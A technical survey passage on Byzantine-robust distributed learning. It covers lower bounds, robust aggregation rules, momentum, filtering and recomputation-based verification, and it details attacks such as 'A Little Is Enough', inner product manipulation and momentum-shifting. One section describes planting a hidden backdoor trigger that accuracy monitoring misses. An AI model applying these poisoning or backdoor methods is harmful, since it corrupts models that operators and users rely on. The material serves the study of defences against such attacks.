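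The robustness coefficient κ, which bounds the squared error as a multiple of the honest workers' variance, therefore can't be below 2 when 40% of the workers are Byzantine. The same calculation for n workers, f of them Byzantine, gives the lower bound f/(n − 2f) mentioned earlier. This bound is 0.125 when 10% of the workers are Byzantine, 0.33 at 20%, 2 at 40% and 24.5 at 49%. An operator who plans for 49% instead of 40% has to accept a worst-case squared error about twelve times as large.

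This error disappears when all honest workers send the same vector, because their variance is zero. If the workers have identical data and exact gradients, the descent method that Allouah and colleagues analyse finds a point where the honest loss is flat, as long as the adversary's share is below one half. In this case the method fails suddenly at one half rather than getting gradually worse as the share grows.

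Liu and colleagues describe the intermediate cases in terms of redundancy. Take any n − f workers and find the model that minimises their total loss, then do the same for any n − 2f of those workers. If the two models are never more than ε apart, the workers' losses have "(2f, ε)-redundancy". Without this property, no deterministic algorithm can guarantee an error of at most ε. With it, an algorithm can guarantee 2ε:

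1. The server collects every worker's full loss function.
2. For each group of n − f workers, it finds the best model and measures how far this moves when only n − 2f members count.
3. It returns the best model of the group for which the largest such movement is smallest.

At least n − 2f members of the chosen group are honest, which keeps the group's answer close to the honest optimum. The procedure is far too slow for practical use, because with 100 workers, ten of them Byzantine, it has to examine about 17 trillion groups.

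Simple rules can do well on small problems of this type. In one test by Liu and colleagues, six workers fitted a line with two parameters, and the redundancy distance ε was 0.089. One worker sent its gradient with the sign reversed. The trimmed mean finished 0.017 from the honest optimum, and a rule that drops the longest gradient finished 0.024 away. The theorem for the second rule doesn't quite cover this result, because it allows a Byzantine share of about 15% for losses with the curvature reported, and one worker in six is 16.7%.

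### Different data and a lower limit

When honest workers hold different data, their gradients differ systematically, and larger batches do not remove the difference. Much of the earlier theory assumed that these differences stay below a fixed bound G for every model. Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023) show in *Robust Distributed Learning* that this assumption fails even for two workers who fit a line through the origin with slope θ. One holds the data point (1, 0) and the other holds (0, 1), so their gradients are θ and 0. The mean gradient is θ/2, and the variance is θ²/4, so the variance grows without limit as θ does.

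They therefore use a weaker condition, (G, B)-gradient dissimilarity, which other researchers had introduced for training without attackers. Let gᵢ be the exact gradient on honest worker i's data and ḡ the mean of these gradients. For every model, the honest workers have to satisfy

the average of ‖gᵢ − ḡ‖² ≤ G² + B²‖ḡ‖².

The mean gradient ḡ is zero at the honest optimum, so G limits how much the workers disagree there. B limits how fast the disagreement grows as the model moves away from that optimum and ḡ gets longer. The two workers with one point each satisfy the condition with G = 0 and B = 1.

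With this condition, the limit on the Byzantine share falls from 1/2 to

f/n < 1/(2 + B²).

The proof again compares two scenarios, but with three groups of workers. Take twelve workers, three of them Byzantine:

- Three workers have a loss that is lowest at a distant point z.
- Six workers have an almost flat loss that is lowest at 0, so their gradients are close to zero.
- Three workers have a loss that is lowest at 0 and as steep as that of the workers who favour z.

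The three who favour z may be Byzantine, or the three with the steep loss at 0 may be. The other six are honest in both scenarios, but they have little influence because their losses are flat. The honest optimum is exactly 0 in the first scenario and close to z in the second, so the server must again choose between two groups of equal size.

The attack requires that honest workers be allowed to differ this much. In the scenario where z is right, three of the nine honest workers have some gradient g and six have almost none. The mean of all nine is g/3, and the average squared distance from it is 2g²/9. This is twice the square of the mean, so the condition allows it if B² = 2. The six losses can then be arbitrarily flat. The flatter they are, the further away z can be for the same G, so the error has no upper bound. For n workers, the ratio of the average squared distance to the square of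 the mean is (n − 2f)/f. The attack therefore works whenever B² is at least this ratio, which is the same as f/n ≥ 1/(2 + B²).

The one-half bound applies among the workers whose data is relevant to what the model is learning. If only a third of the honest workers hold text in a certain language, Byzantine workers need only match that third in number to corrupt what the model learns about that language. If the other honest workers have zero gradients, the share of honest workers with relevant data is 1/(1 + B²).

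| B² | Honest workers with relevant data | Limit on the Byzantine share | Most Byzantine workers allowed out of 100 | Error factor with 10 out of 100 Byzantine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | all | 1/2 | 49 | 0.125 |
| 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 33 | 0.143 |
| 2 | 1/3 | 1/4 | 24 | 0.167 |
| 7 | 1/8 | 1/9 | 11 | 1.0 |

The error factor in the table is f/(n − (2 + B²)f). Below the limit, the loss exceeds its minimum by at least this factor times G²/(8μ) in the worst case, where μ measures how strongly the loss curves upwards. Allouah and colleagues also prove that, under gradient descent with a robust rule, the average squared length of the honest gradient settles at no more than κG²/(1 − κB²), provided κB² is below one. If κ had its smallest possible value, f/(n − 2f), this result would give exactly the same limit and error factor.

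They know of no rule that reaches this value. Nearest-neighbour mixing has the right order of magnitude, but with a large proven constant. It turns a rule with coefficient κ into one with a coefficient of at most 8f/(n − f) · (κ + 1). For B² = 2, the convergence theorem requires a coefficient below 1/2, which the proven bound guarantees only if fewer than one worker in 17 is Byzantine, while the theoretical limit is one in four.

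B is also hard to determine for a given training run, because the condition must hold for every possible model. Allouah and colleagues estimated it by checking 101 models along a straight line. For convex losses, they prove that B² = 2L/μ − 1 always suffices, where L is the largest curvature of any honest worker's loss. If L is ten times μ, this gives B² = 19 and no guarantee above a share of 1/21, although the smallest valid B may be much lower. *From Inexact Gradients to Byzantine Robustness* (2026) restates the limit for any distributed algorithm and gives another bound on B², based on how similar the workers' losses are in curvature.

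Allouah and colleagues then tested the lower limit in experiments. They gave each of ten honest workers handwritten digits from a single class and added between one and nine Byzantine workers, who reversed the signs of their gradients. The server combined nearest-neighbour mixing with Krum, the trimmed mean, or one of the two medians. All four combinations failed when Byzantine workers made up about a quarter of the total, far below one half. The main text puts the failure just above a quarter and the appendix just below it, which is a difference of one attacker, since three make up 23% of the total and four make up 29%.

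The experiment shows that these rules can fail well before one half, but it doesn't establish the exact limit. A stronger attack than reversing signs might have succeeded with fewer Byzantine workers, and another rule might have tolerated more. Very different data do not always cause early failure. In another of their tests, seven honest workers held one data point each, and training still converged when three Byzantine workers (30% of the total) used known attacks.

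Ruan and colleagues extended the analysis in 2026 to the noisy gradients that workers compute in practice. Without further measures, noise adds an error of order κσ²/(1 − κB²). If each worker sends a running average of its gradients (momentum), this error fades over time because noise in different steps partly cancels. The error due to differences between workers' data remains, because each worker's data are the same in every step and averaging cannot cancel their effect. Ruan and colleagues prove that this remaining error is unavoidable for this kind of algorithm.

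The lower limit matters when participants train on different data, as in federated learning, where phones or hospitals keep their data to themselves. In a company data centre, every worker normally draws random batches from one dataset, so B and G are zero and honest gradients differ only by noise. A volunteer project can avoid the lower limit by giving all participants batches from the same public dataset, which also allows their gradients to be recomputed.

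### Remedies for heterogeneous data

A server that can't redistribute the data can still make the vectors more alike before applying a robust rule. In bucketing, proposed by Karimireddy and colleagues, the server randomly sorts the vectors into small groups and passes only the group averages to the rule. Averaging in pairs roughly halves the variance between honest vectors. But as with the group averages of Chen and colleagues, one Byzantine worker can corrupt a whole group. Among 16 workers in eight pairs, four Byzantine workers can corrupt half the pairs, so the worst-case limit drops from one half of the workers to one quarter.

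Bucketing relies on luck, because it sorts workers at random and some arrangements favour the attackers more than others. Nearest-neighbour mixing has no such randomness. In *Fixing by Mixing*, Allouah and colleagues compared the two on handwritten digits under five attacks, with very different data on each worker and four Byzantine workers out of 17. The table gives each method's accuracy under the attack that hurt it most. Without attackers, the model reached 98.0%.

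| Rule | Alone | With bucketing | With nearest-neighbour mixing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 10.2% | 36.1% | 70.1% |
| Geometric median | 57.9% | 39.8% | 75.3% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 19.5% | 42.8% | 75.2% |
| Trimmed mean | 27.5% | 42.8% | 79.0% |

Mixing gave the best worst case for every rule, but even the best combination lost 19 percentage points. Against one attack, the geometric median reached 92.0% alone and only 81.3% with mixing, but a server doesn't know which attack to expect, so the worst case is the better guide. The figures somewhat overstate the performance of all the methods, because they record the highest accuracy at any point in the run rather than the accuracy at the end.

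An earlier remedy, from Li and colleagues, lets the workers keep different models. Each honest worker trains its own copy, with a penalty for differing from the server's copy, and sends that copy instead of a gradient. For each parameter, the server moves its own value a fixed amount toward each worker's value, however far apart the two are. A Byzantine worker that sends a value of one billion therefore has no more influence than one that sends a value slightly above the server's.

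This limits every worker, honest or malicious, to one vote per parameter, so a worker with the only examples of a rare digit can't make up for being outnumbered by sending a larger gradient. According to *Fixing by Mixing*, the proof also needs a strongly convex loss, a condition that neural networks rarely meet.

### When the plain mean does better

All these remedies are meant to keep a robust rule from treating honest but unusual workers as attackers. Peng and colleagues asked whether the server should use such a rule at all if the attackers are weak. They considered label poisoning, a form of data poisoning in which only the labels are wrong. Their example is a secure email system whose users can mark spam as legitimate but can't alter the software that computes the gradients.

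A wrong label can only do limited harm, even to the plain mean. Suppose a poisoned worker's gradient is never further than A from the honest mean. If a share δ of the workers is poisoned, the mean of all gradients is off by at most δA. This holds for any δ below one, even above one half, because the attackers can no longer invent a task whose answer is arbitrarily far away. The bound is weak when δ is high. With 90% of workers poisoned, the mean may be off by 0.9A.

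Robust rules have a different error, which depends on the honest workers. Let ξ be the largest distance between any honest worker's gradient and the honest mean. When the data are so different that A and ξ are of similar size, Peng and colleagues obtain these squared errors, up to constant factors:

| Rule | Squared error |
|---|---|
| Mean | δ²ξ² |
| Trimmed mean | δ²ξ²/(1 − 2δ)² |
| CenteredClip | δξ² |
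| Best possible | δ²ξ² |

With 10% of workers poisoned, the upper bound for the trimmed mean is about 1.6 times the bound for the mean, and with 40% poisoned it is 25 times as large. At 10%, the bound for CenteredClip is ten times the bound for the mean. Because these are upper bounds, they don't prove on their own that the mean does better in any given run.

The experiments partly support the theory. Peng and colleagues trained classifiers on handwritten digits with ten workers, one of them poisoned. When each worker had data from a single class, the mean was the most accurate rule. All rules were less accurate than training without an attack, as expected, because the poisoned worker held the only examples of its digit. When all workers had similar data, the ranking changed, and for the simplest model the mean was clearly less accurate than the robust rules. This matches an earlier result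 by Yin and colleagues, in which the median worked better than the mean when some labels were false. When the workers' data differed moderately, two other robust rules were the most accurate on the simplest model.

The mean is therefore a reasonable choice only if the data differ greatly and the attackers can't send arbitrary gradients. *Tight Stability Bounds for Robust Distributed Learning* finds that Byzantine workers, who can send arbitrary gradients, can harm a model's performance on new data more than poisoned data can. On an open network, participants run the training software on their own machines and can change it. Someone who can falsify labels there can usually also send any vector, and one such vector is enough to ruin the mean.

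## Small distortions that add up over many steps

In the seven-worker example, the median withstood two attackers who each sent −100. They can shift the median just as far by sending ordinary values. The honest gradients are 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2, and their median is 1.0. If both attackers report 0.8, as one honest worker also does, the median of all seven drops to 0.9. The plain mean would be 0.94, so the median does worse here than the mean it replaced.

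A gradient of 0.9 still points the right way, and one such step does little harm, but the error matters near the end of training. Suppose the loss is μx²/2, so the true gradient is μx, and the honest values always range from 0.2 below it to 0.2 above it. If the attackers copy the lowest honest value at every step, the median is always 0.1 too low. Once the true gradient has fallen to 0.1, the median is zero and training stops at x = 0.1/μ, where the loss is 0.005/μ above its minimum. A smaller step size doesn't help, because it reduces the attackers' effect and the honest workers' correction equally.

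### "A Little Is Enough"

Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg (2019), in *A Little Is Enough*, turned this idea into an attack on neural networks. In their setting each worker sends its updated parameters instead of a gradient. For each parameter, the attackers work out the mean and the standard deviation s of the workers' values, and they all send

mean + z · s.

The attackers shift their values z standard deviations from the mean, making z as large as they can while a few honest values still lie further out. To control the median of n values, f attackers need ⌊n/2 + 1⌋ − f honest values beyond their own. With 24 attackers among 50 workers, that is two. About 4% of a normal distribution lies more than 1.75 standard deviations above the mean, and 4% of 50 is two, so Baruch and colleagues set z to 1.75. This is slightly optimistic because only 26 of the 50 workers are honest, and two out of 26 is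 7.7%, which gives a z of about 1.43.

The attackers can estimate the mean and s by doing the honest calculation on their own batches, without seeing anyone else's data. An adversary much weaker than the all-knowing one in the proofs can therefore carry out the attack.

Krum fails because it measures distance over all coordinates together. If d coordinates vary independently, each with standard deviation s, the squared distance between two honest vectors is about 2ds², while the squared distance between an attacker's vector and an honest one is about (1 + z²)ds². When z is below 1, the attacker's vector is closer to the honest vectors than they are to each other. The attackers also send identical vectors, and the zero distance between these copies lowers their Krum scores further.

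Baruch and colleagues tested the attack with 51 workers on two image datasets, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes). On CIFAR-10, about 20% of the workers were attackers, and they shifted every parameter by one standard deviation. Bulyan, one of the rules, selects candidates by applying Krum repeatedly and then takes their trimmed mean. The reported drops in accuracy must be relative, since the network reached only 59.6% without an attack.

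| Rule | Relative fall in accuracy | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|
| Krum | 66% | about 20% |
| Bulyan | 52% | about 29% |
| Trimmed mean | 45% | about 33% |
| Plain mean | 28% | about 43% |

When every worker shifted its parameters by one standard deviation and the server averaged them, the network reached 20.9% accuracy. Krum's accuracy was almost the same, which suggests that Krum selected an attacker's vector in nearly every round. Even when only 5% of workers were attackers, Krum's accuracy fell by a third.

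The plain mean did best because it diluted the shift to a fifth of a standard deviation. An attacker who expects the server to use the mean can have one worker send a huge vector while the others send the small shifts. The networks were small even for 2019, so the exact losses may not carry over to larger models. The conference version of *A Little Is Enough* reports that fewer than 25% of workers could also cut accuracy by 50% on CIFAR-100.

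Much smaller shifts can plant a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes the model give an answer the attacker chose. Twelve of the 51 workers trained the model to output "0" for any image with a bright square in one corner, using z = 0.2. On MNIST, the trigger worked on at least 99.9% of marked images under Krum, Bulyan and the trimmed mean. Accuracy on ordinary images fell by less than one percentage point, so an operator who monitored only accuracy would probably not notice the backdoor.

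### Inner product manipulation

Xie, Koyejo and Gupta (2019), in *Fall of Empires*, attacked the direction of the update. A small step lowers the loss only if the aggregate F has a positive inner product with the true gradient g, that is, if ⟨g, F⟩ > 0. Many guarantees limit only the distance between F and g. Near a minimum g is close to zero, so a vector within the permitted distance can point the opposite way. To produce such a vector, every Byzantine worker sends

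−ε · (mean of the honest gradients).

The attackers' best ε depends on the aggregation rule. Against the median, they want ε large enough to put their values beyond all the honest ones. With 12 attackers among 25 workers, the median is then whichever of the 13 honest values is closest to the attackers' values. Xie and colleagues prove that the median's expected value has the wrong sign in every coordinate where the true gradient is less than 1/√12, or about 0.29, of the noise's standard deviation.

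Krum ignores vectors far from the others, so the attackers choose a small ε. In an example from the paper, six honest workers send 0, 0.02, 0.14, 0.26, 0.38 and 0.5, and three attackers send −0.1. Krum selects −0.1 because each attacker's value has two identical copies and two honest values close by. The mean of the nine values, 0.11, has the correct sign.

In experiments on CIFAR-10 with 25 workers, 12 attackers defeated the median with ε at 0.1 and at 10. Eleven attackers defeated Krum with ε at 0.1, 0.5 and 1, but not at 10. Because attackers made up 48% and 44% of the workers, close to one half, these tests are less informative about small minorities than those of Baruch and colleagues. The results do not contradict Krum's theorem, which applies only when the gradient outweighs the noise. Xie and colleagues point out that this condition must fail as training converges.

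### Why the server has to know who sent what

Karimireddy and colleagues proved that permutation-invariant methods are vulnerable to such attacks. A method is permutation-invariant if shuffling the gradients among the workers in every round doesn't change its output. The median, the trimmed mean and Krum have this property. So does CenteredClip on its own, because it starts from its previous output, which doesn't record which worker sent which gradient.

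Take any permutation-invariant method and let it run for t steps with n workers, where δn ≥ 4(1 + log t). Then there is a training problem on which

E[f(x_t)] − f(x*) ≥ C · δσ²/μ,

where f is the loss, x* is its minimum and C is a fixed constant. The number μ measures strong convexity: at every point y, the loss lies at least (μ/2)‖y − x‖² above its tangent plane at any other point x. A small μ allows a flat valley, in which a slight bias in the gradient moves the stopping point a long way. In the example at the start of this section, δ is 2/7 and σ² is 0.02, so δσ²/μ is about 0.0057/μ, close to the actual error of 0.005/μ.

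The proof compares two situations, which are easiest to see with 1,000 workers:

- All 1,000 workers are honest. In each round, each worker has a 2% chance of drawing a rare kind of example, whose gradient is about 7σ lower than the usual one. These rare gradients are genuine and move the best model to a different place.
- There are no rare examples. In each round, some of 120 Byzantine workers send invented gradients of the same size, as many as chance would have produced.

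The server receives the same vectors in both situations, apart from their order. A permutation-invariant method therefore produces the same model in both, and that model is wrong in at least one. Running more steps doesn't help, nor does adding workers if the share of attackers stays the same.

A server that records which workers send the rare gradients can tell the two cases apart after a hundred rounds or so. When everyone is honest, all 1,000 workers send them, each about once in 50 rounds. In the other case, the same 120 workers send them all, each about once in six rounds.

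Larger batches are the other way to reduce the error, because they lower σ², but they take a lot of computation. Dorfman, Yehya and Levy (2024), in *Dynamic Byzantine-Robust Learning*, calculate that a run of T steps would need batches of order T, so each worker would compute on the order of T² gradients.

### Worker momentum

Karimireddy and colleagues proposed a cheaper remedy based on momentum, the running average of gradients mentioned earlier. At every step, worker i updates its average mᵢ with its new gradient gᵢ:

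mᵢ ← β · mᵢ + (1 − β) · gᵢ.

Each worker sends mᵢ, a running average of its gradients, instead of gᵢ, and the server applies a robust rule to these averages. The average covers roughly the last ten gradients with β = 0.9 and the last hundred with β = 0.99. Averaging partly cancels honest noise, but not a bias in the same direction at every step. If the model changes slowly, the variance of the honest noise settles at (1 − β)/(1 + β) times σ², which is about 5% of σ² for β = 0.9 and 0.5% for β = 0.99.

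In the seven-worker example, β = 0.9 reduces the honest standard deviation from 0.14 to about 0.03. An attacker who keeps reporting 0.8 is now more than six standard deviations from the honest mean of 1.0. Attackers can avoid standing out by reporting values closer to the mean, but then they do less harm. If the honest values keep the same pattern on the smaller scale, copying the lowest one shifts the median by 0.023 instead of 0.1.

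The theorem covers any rule that meets the definition of a robust aggregator by Karimireddy and colleagues, and it does not need a convex loss. Up to constants, the average squared length of the true gradient over T steps is at most of order

σ · √((1/n + δ)/T).

This error bound goes to zero as the run gets longer, which the lower bound rules out for permutation-invariant methods. The attackers still slow training down. With 100 workers, ten of them Byzantine, 1/n + δ is 0.11, about the same as for nine workers with no attackers. The full bound also multiplies δ by the rule's constant c, which is 4,000 in the proof for CenteredClip, so the guarantee is much weaker than this comparison suggests. In addition, 1 − β has to shrink in proportion to 1/√T, so longer runs need momentum that averages over more past steps.

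The experiments are more encouraging. In the earlier tests with 25 workers, Karimireddy and colleagues trained a 20-layer network on CIFAR-10 with only 32 examples per worker and step, which makes the honest gradients noisy and the attacks stronger. Without momentum, every robust rule, including CenteredClip, lost considerable accuracy under the attack of Baruch and colleagues. Momentum generally improved all the rules. CenteredClip with momentum came very close to the accuracy of attack-free training against both this attack with five Byzantine workers and inner product manipulation with 11.

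Differences between workers' data remain a problem. *A Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Nesterov's Momentum* (2025) notes that these differences make the workers' momentum vectors drift apart, which can weaken or even break robust aggregation.

Attackers can also adapt to momentum. *Byzantine-Robust Muon* (2026) studies robust aggregation for Muon, an optimiser that orthogonalises the momentum before each update. In one of its attacks, five of 25 workers all send

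ḡ − s√G · sign(ḡ) ⊙ σ_m,

where ḡ and σ_m are the mean and the coordinate-wise standard deviation of the honest momentum vectors, G is the number of honest workers and ⊙ multiplies coordinate by coordinate. With 20 honest workers and the lowest strength tested, s = 0.1, this is a shift of 0.45 standard deviations against the honest direction in every coordinate. The attackers measure the noise after momentum has reduced it, so they can still hide in what remains. In an experiment in *Tight Stability Bounds for Robust Distributed Learning*, the attackers instead search numerically for the largest value that the server's rule will keep selecting and send it from then on.

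Other defences also reduce the noise in honest workers' gradients. One is variance reduction, in which workers use earlier gradients to correct new ones. *Theoretical Foundations of Communication-Efficient, Robust, and Practical Distributed and Federated Optimization* (2026) traces its use against Byzantine workers to a 2020 method, Byrd-SAGA, which pairs it with the geometric median. *Accelerating Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning with Compressed Communication via Double Momentum* (2026) found that two layers of momentum reduced variance about as much as an explicit variance-reduction method, Byz-VR-MARINA. In tests of four attacks with eight Byzantine workers out of 20, double momentum converged quickly, while Byz-VR-MARINA fluctuated strongly. The main test was a small two-class problem, far simpler than training a language model.

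### Filtering workers by their record

The server can also record each worker's gradients itself and exclude workers whose gradients are inaccurate when averaged over many steps. *Byzantine Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Alistarh, Allen-Zhu and Li, 2018) does this for convex losses. The server averages all the gradients each worker has sent so far. After k steps, an honest worker's average should be within about 1/√k of the average true gradient, so the server permanently removes any worker that is further away. A similar test uses the inner product of each gradient with the model's displacement from its starting point. Attackers can pass both tests only if their distortions are too small to matter much.

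Allen-Zhu, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Byzantine-Resilient Non-Convex Stochastic Gradient Descent*, extended the approach to losses that are not convex, which include those of neural networks. Their algorithm, SafeguardSGD, works as follows:

1. The server adds up each worker's gradients over a short and a long window of steps.
2. For each window, it finds a worker whose sum is close to those of more than half of all workers.
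3. It removes every worker whose sum is too far from this reference, and takes the plain mean of the remaining gradients.

A steady bias shows up in the sums because it grows in proportion to the number of steps, while honest noise grows only with the square root of that number. In the seven-worker example, the sum for an attacker who always reports 0.2 too little is 20 too low after 100 steps, while the standard deviation of an honest worker's sum is 1.4.

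Both algorithms tolerate any Byzantine share δ below one half, but filtering has a better theoretical rate than momentum. With n workers, the bound on the number of steps needed to reach a given gradient length is proportional to 1/n + δ² for SafeguardSGD, which uses filtering, and to 1/n + δ for momentum. Ignoring constants and logarithms, ten attackers among 100 workers double the bound for filtering and multiply the bound for momentum by 11. For convex losses, Alistarh and colleagues proved that no algorithm can avoid the δ² term.

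The better rate depends on the stronger assumption that every honest gradient is within a fixed distance of the true one. Karimireddy and colleagues object that this excludes even normally distributed noise. Allen-Zhu and colleagues had already noted in a footnote that their results also hold if large deviations are as rare as in a normal distribution. The objection still applies to the long-tailed gradients common in language tasks. Karimireddy and colleagues also consider permanent removal risky, because the server might remove an honest worker by mistake.

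### When the Byzantine workers change

Momentum and filtering both assume that the same workers are Byzantine throughout the run. If the attackers could take over a new random set of workers in every round, the 120 Byzantine workers in the 1,000-worker example would no longer stand out, because the invented gradients would come from all the workers in turn, as genuine ones do. Karimireddy and colleagues conclude that in that case their lower bound applies to every algorithm, with or without memory.

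An attacker can defeat momentum with far fewer changes of worker, only about √T in a run of T steps. Dorfman and colleagues describe an attack on three workers, only one of which is Byzantine at any time. The attacker controls worker 1 until that worker's momentum is off by some vector v, then moves to worker 2, then to worker 3, and then back to worker 1. Worker 1 is honest while the attacker is away, but its running average still contains the old false gradients. With β = 0.99, the attacker moves every 33 steps, and about half of v is left when it returns to worker 1. All three workers are therefore always biased in the same direction, and no aggregation rule can remove the bias. The attacker can make v as large as it likes.

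A method with a longer memory takes longer to recover from a change. Dorfman and colleagues compare how much history each method depends on. The last column leaves out constants, so only the order of magnitude is meaningful.

| Method | Steps of history in a run of T steps | For T = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Alistarh and colleagues | T | 10,000 |
| SafeguardSGD | T^(5/8) | 316 |
| Worker momentum | √T | 100 |
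| DynaBRO | log T, on average | 13 |

DynaBRO, their own method, needs no memory from one round to the next. In each round the server draws a random number J, which equals 1 with probability 1/2, 2 with probability 1/4, and so on. Every worker averages 2^J gradients at the current model. The server applies a robust rule to the workers' single gradients, to their averages over half the batch and to their averages over the full batch. Calling the results g⁰, g^(J−1) and g^J, it updates the model with

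g⁰ + 2^J · (g^J − g^(J−1)).

The factor 2^J cancels the probability of drawing J, so the intermediate terms drop out in expectation, leaving the result for a batch of about T gradients. Each round requires computing only about log T gradients on average. If g^J and g^(J−1) are suspiciously far apart, the server uses g⁰ alone.

The set of attackers can change after every round, provided attackers are always a minority. This is compatible with the lower bound because the large batches reduce the noise within a round, while the set stays the same. DynaBRO can also tolerate changes partway through a round, in up to about √T rounds, without a worse convergence rate. This result needs the same kind of bounded-noise assumption as filtering.

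Dorfman and colleagues tested this on MNIST with 17 workers, eight of them Byzantine, and changed which workers were Byzantine at regular intervals. Momentum with β = 0.99 failed when the set changed every 100 rounds, while β = 0.9 still worked well when it changed every 20. DynaBRO was stable even when it changed every five. On CIFAR-10, momentum was slightly better when few workers were Byzantine at a time, and DynaBRO was clearly better when there were more.

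The set of attackers can also change because not every worker takes part in every round. Otsuka, Takezawa and Yamada (2025), in *Delayed Momentum Aggregation*, consider 25 workers, five of them Byzantine, where each worker has a 10% chance of joining a round. Byzantine workers are 20% of the total but a majority of the participants in about one round in 13. The paper's method, DeMoA, stores each worker's last momentum vector, scales it down as it ages and aggregates all 25 vectors every round, so the attackers remain a minority.

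When Otsuka and colleagues trained an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10, two methods that used only the current participants collapsed in the first epoch, and DeMoA had the highest final accuracy in most settings. However, DeMoA did poorly with some aggregation rules, and the experiments did not include an attack designed to exploit the stored vectors. The proof also covers only much smaller shares of Byzantine workers than the experiments did. In their simplified case with c = 10, it allows fewer than one Byzantine worker in 540 at this participation rate.

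## Checking a gradient by computing it again

The methods described so far compare gradients from different batches, so an attacker can hide a small distortion in gradient noise. If the training data are public and everyone knows which examples each worker received, anyone with the parameters, the batch and the random seed can recompute a worker's gradient and detect the distortion. In the seven-worker example, the attackers reported 0.8 to match an honest worker's report. If an attacker's own batch gives 1.05, recomputing the gradient shows that the attacker's report is false, even though it matches the honest one.

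Such a check also removes a premise of the one-half bound, because the server no longer has only the workers' messages to go on.

Gradients cannot be checked by recomputation when the data are private. Nobody else can repeat a hospital's calculation on its private records, and a worker that invents its records can compute a correct gradient from them. Gupta and Vaidya (2019) point out in *Randomized Reactive Redundancy for Byzantine Fault-Tolerance in Parallelized Learning* that the server would then have to validate the data as well as the gradients. Konstantinidis, Vaswani and Ramamoorthy (2022) state in *Detection and Mitigation of Byzantine Attacks in Distributed Training* that their method and related ones, which assume a reliable server that holds the whole dataset, do not apply to federated learning.

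### Outvoting the liars

In DRACO (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2018), several workers compute each gradient and the server accepts the majority answer. Tolerating s adversarial workers requires 2s + 1 copies of each gradient, so tolerating three requires seven. With 21 workers, the server forms three groups of seven, gives every worker in a group the same examples, takes the majority gradient from each group and adds up the three results. Even if all three adversarial workers are in one group, the four honest workers there still form a majority.

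The DRACO paper also proves that no scheme can recover the exact sum with fewer copies. With six copies, there could be three liars and three honest workers, and the argument behind the one-half bound would apply.

In return, the update is exactly what it would be without attackers. This holds without assumptions about gradient noise or the shape of the loss. It also holds if the attackers change every round, because the vote uses nothing from earlier rounds.

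The number of copies needed of each gradient depends on the number of Byzantine workers, not their share. Ten Byzantine workers among 100 require 21 copies, and 100 among 1,000 require 201. As the share approaches one half, every worker has to compute every gradient, which is the full replication that Blanchard and colleagues rejected.

Chen and colleagues measured how much recomputing gradients slows training. They trained the image network ResNet-152 on 45 machines, five of them Byzantine. Computing the gradients took 20.8 seconds per step instead of 1.64, but the whole step took only about 2.3 times as long, 68 seconds instead of 30, because sending the gradients already took most of the time. With faster connections, the slowdown would be closer to the full factor of 11.

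Smaller groups need less computation but no longer guarantee an exact gradient. Konstantinidis and colleagues report that the guarantee of one such scheme, DETOX, holds only when fewer than one worker in 40 is Byzantine and those workers are chosen at random. In their own scheme, Aspis, every pair of workers shares some tasks. An honest worker can disagree only with Byzantine workers, so if at most q workers are Byzantine, any worker that disagrees with more than q others must be Byzantine. Attackers can stay within that limit by falsifying their results on only some tasks, and a fraction of the gradients may then still be wrong.

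### Extra copies only after a mismatch

It takes fewer copies to notice a lie than to correct it. If at most f workers are Byzantine, any f + 1 workers include an honest one, so f + 1 identical answers must be right. Gupta and Vaidya build on this fact:

1. The server gives each example to f + 1 workers and compares their gradients.
2. If the gradients agree, the server uses them.
3. If they differ, f more workers compute the gradient, and the majority of the 2f + 1 answers shows both the correct value and who lied.
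4. The server excludes the liars from the rest of the run.

Each mismatch exposes at least one Byzantine worker, so with f Byzantine workers the server needs the extra copies in at most f steps of the run. When f is three, a normal step requires four copies instead of DRACO's seven. Unlike DRACO, the method assumes that the same workers are Byzantine throughout.

In the randomised version, the server runs this procedure only with probability q in each step and otherwise uses a single copy. Gupta and Vaidya define efficiency as the fraction of computed gradients that go into the update, and show that its expected value is at least

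1 − q · 2f/(2f + 1).

With f = 3 and q = 0.05 this is 95.7%, but because the figure is an average over steps, it understates the extra computation that checking requires. A step with a check takes four times the normal work, so the total work rises by a factor of about 1 + qf, or 1.15. With 100 Byzantine workers and the same q, the factor would be 6.

At this rate, a worker that sends a false gradient at every step has less than a 1% chance of going undetected for 100 steps. Until the server catches it, 95% of its false gradients go into the model. Gupta and Vaidya accept this because, in their analysis, SGD converges from any starting point once the false gradients stop. A single very large vector can still ruin a neural network in one step, and they suggest combining the checks with a filter on the gradients.

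The vote in step 3 requires an honest majority. The paper also mentions a variant in which the server recomputes gradients itself. The server's own result then settles any mismatch, no matter how many workers send false gradients.

### Committing to an answer before the check

The server in this scheme decides whether to check a step only after the gradients have arrived. If dishonest workers knew in advance which steps it would check, they could send correct gradients in those steps alone. They could also avoid being caught if they were able to replace a false gradient with a correct one after learning of the check.

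When the check happens much later, or someone other than the server does it, storing every gradient and model version takes too much space. Workers can publish a hash instead. A hash function such as SHA-256 turns data of any size into 32 bytes, and nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same hash. A worker that publishes the hash of a result therefore commits to that result without sending it.

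A Merkle tree extends this to many results. The worker hashes each result, then hashes the hashes in pairs, and continues until a single hash, the root, remains. The worker can later prove that one of 1,024 saved states belongs to a published root by revealing that state and ten hashes, which take up 320 bytes.

*SciCheck* (2026) describes such a procedure for checking a scientist's training run. The scientist divides the run into segments and publishes a root at the end of each pass through the data. The verifier then picks segments at random, using a number that did not exist when the scientist published the root, such as the hash of the next block on a blockchain.

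### A referee for a single operation

Hashes also make it possible to settle a disagreement without a vote. Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues (2025), in *Verde*, adapt a method called refereed delegation, which Canetti, Riva and Rothblum developed for ordinary programs in 2013. A client gives the same training job to two or more trainers, each of whom does all of it. If the hashes of their final models match, the client accepts the model. Otherwise a referee, who may be the client and needs little computing power, looks for the point at which they diverged:

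1. Each trainer sends the hashes of, say, 20 states spread over the run. The referee finds the last state on which they agree and the first on which they differ.
2. The trainers repeat only the stretch in between, with 20 more closely spaced states, and continue in this way until a single training step is left. In a run of 8,000 steps, the stretch shrinks to 400 steps, then 20, then one.
3. They break this step down into operations, such as matrix multiplications, and send hashes of each operation's inputs and outputs. The referee finds the first operation on which they differ.
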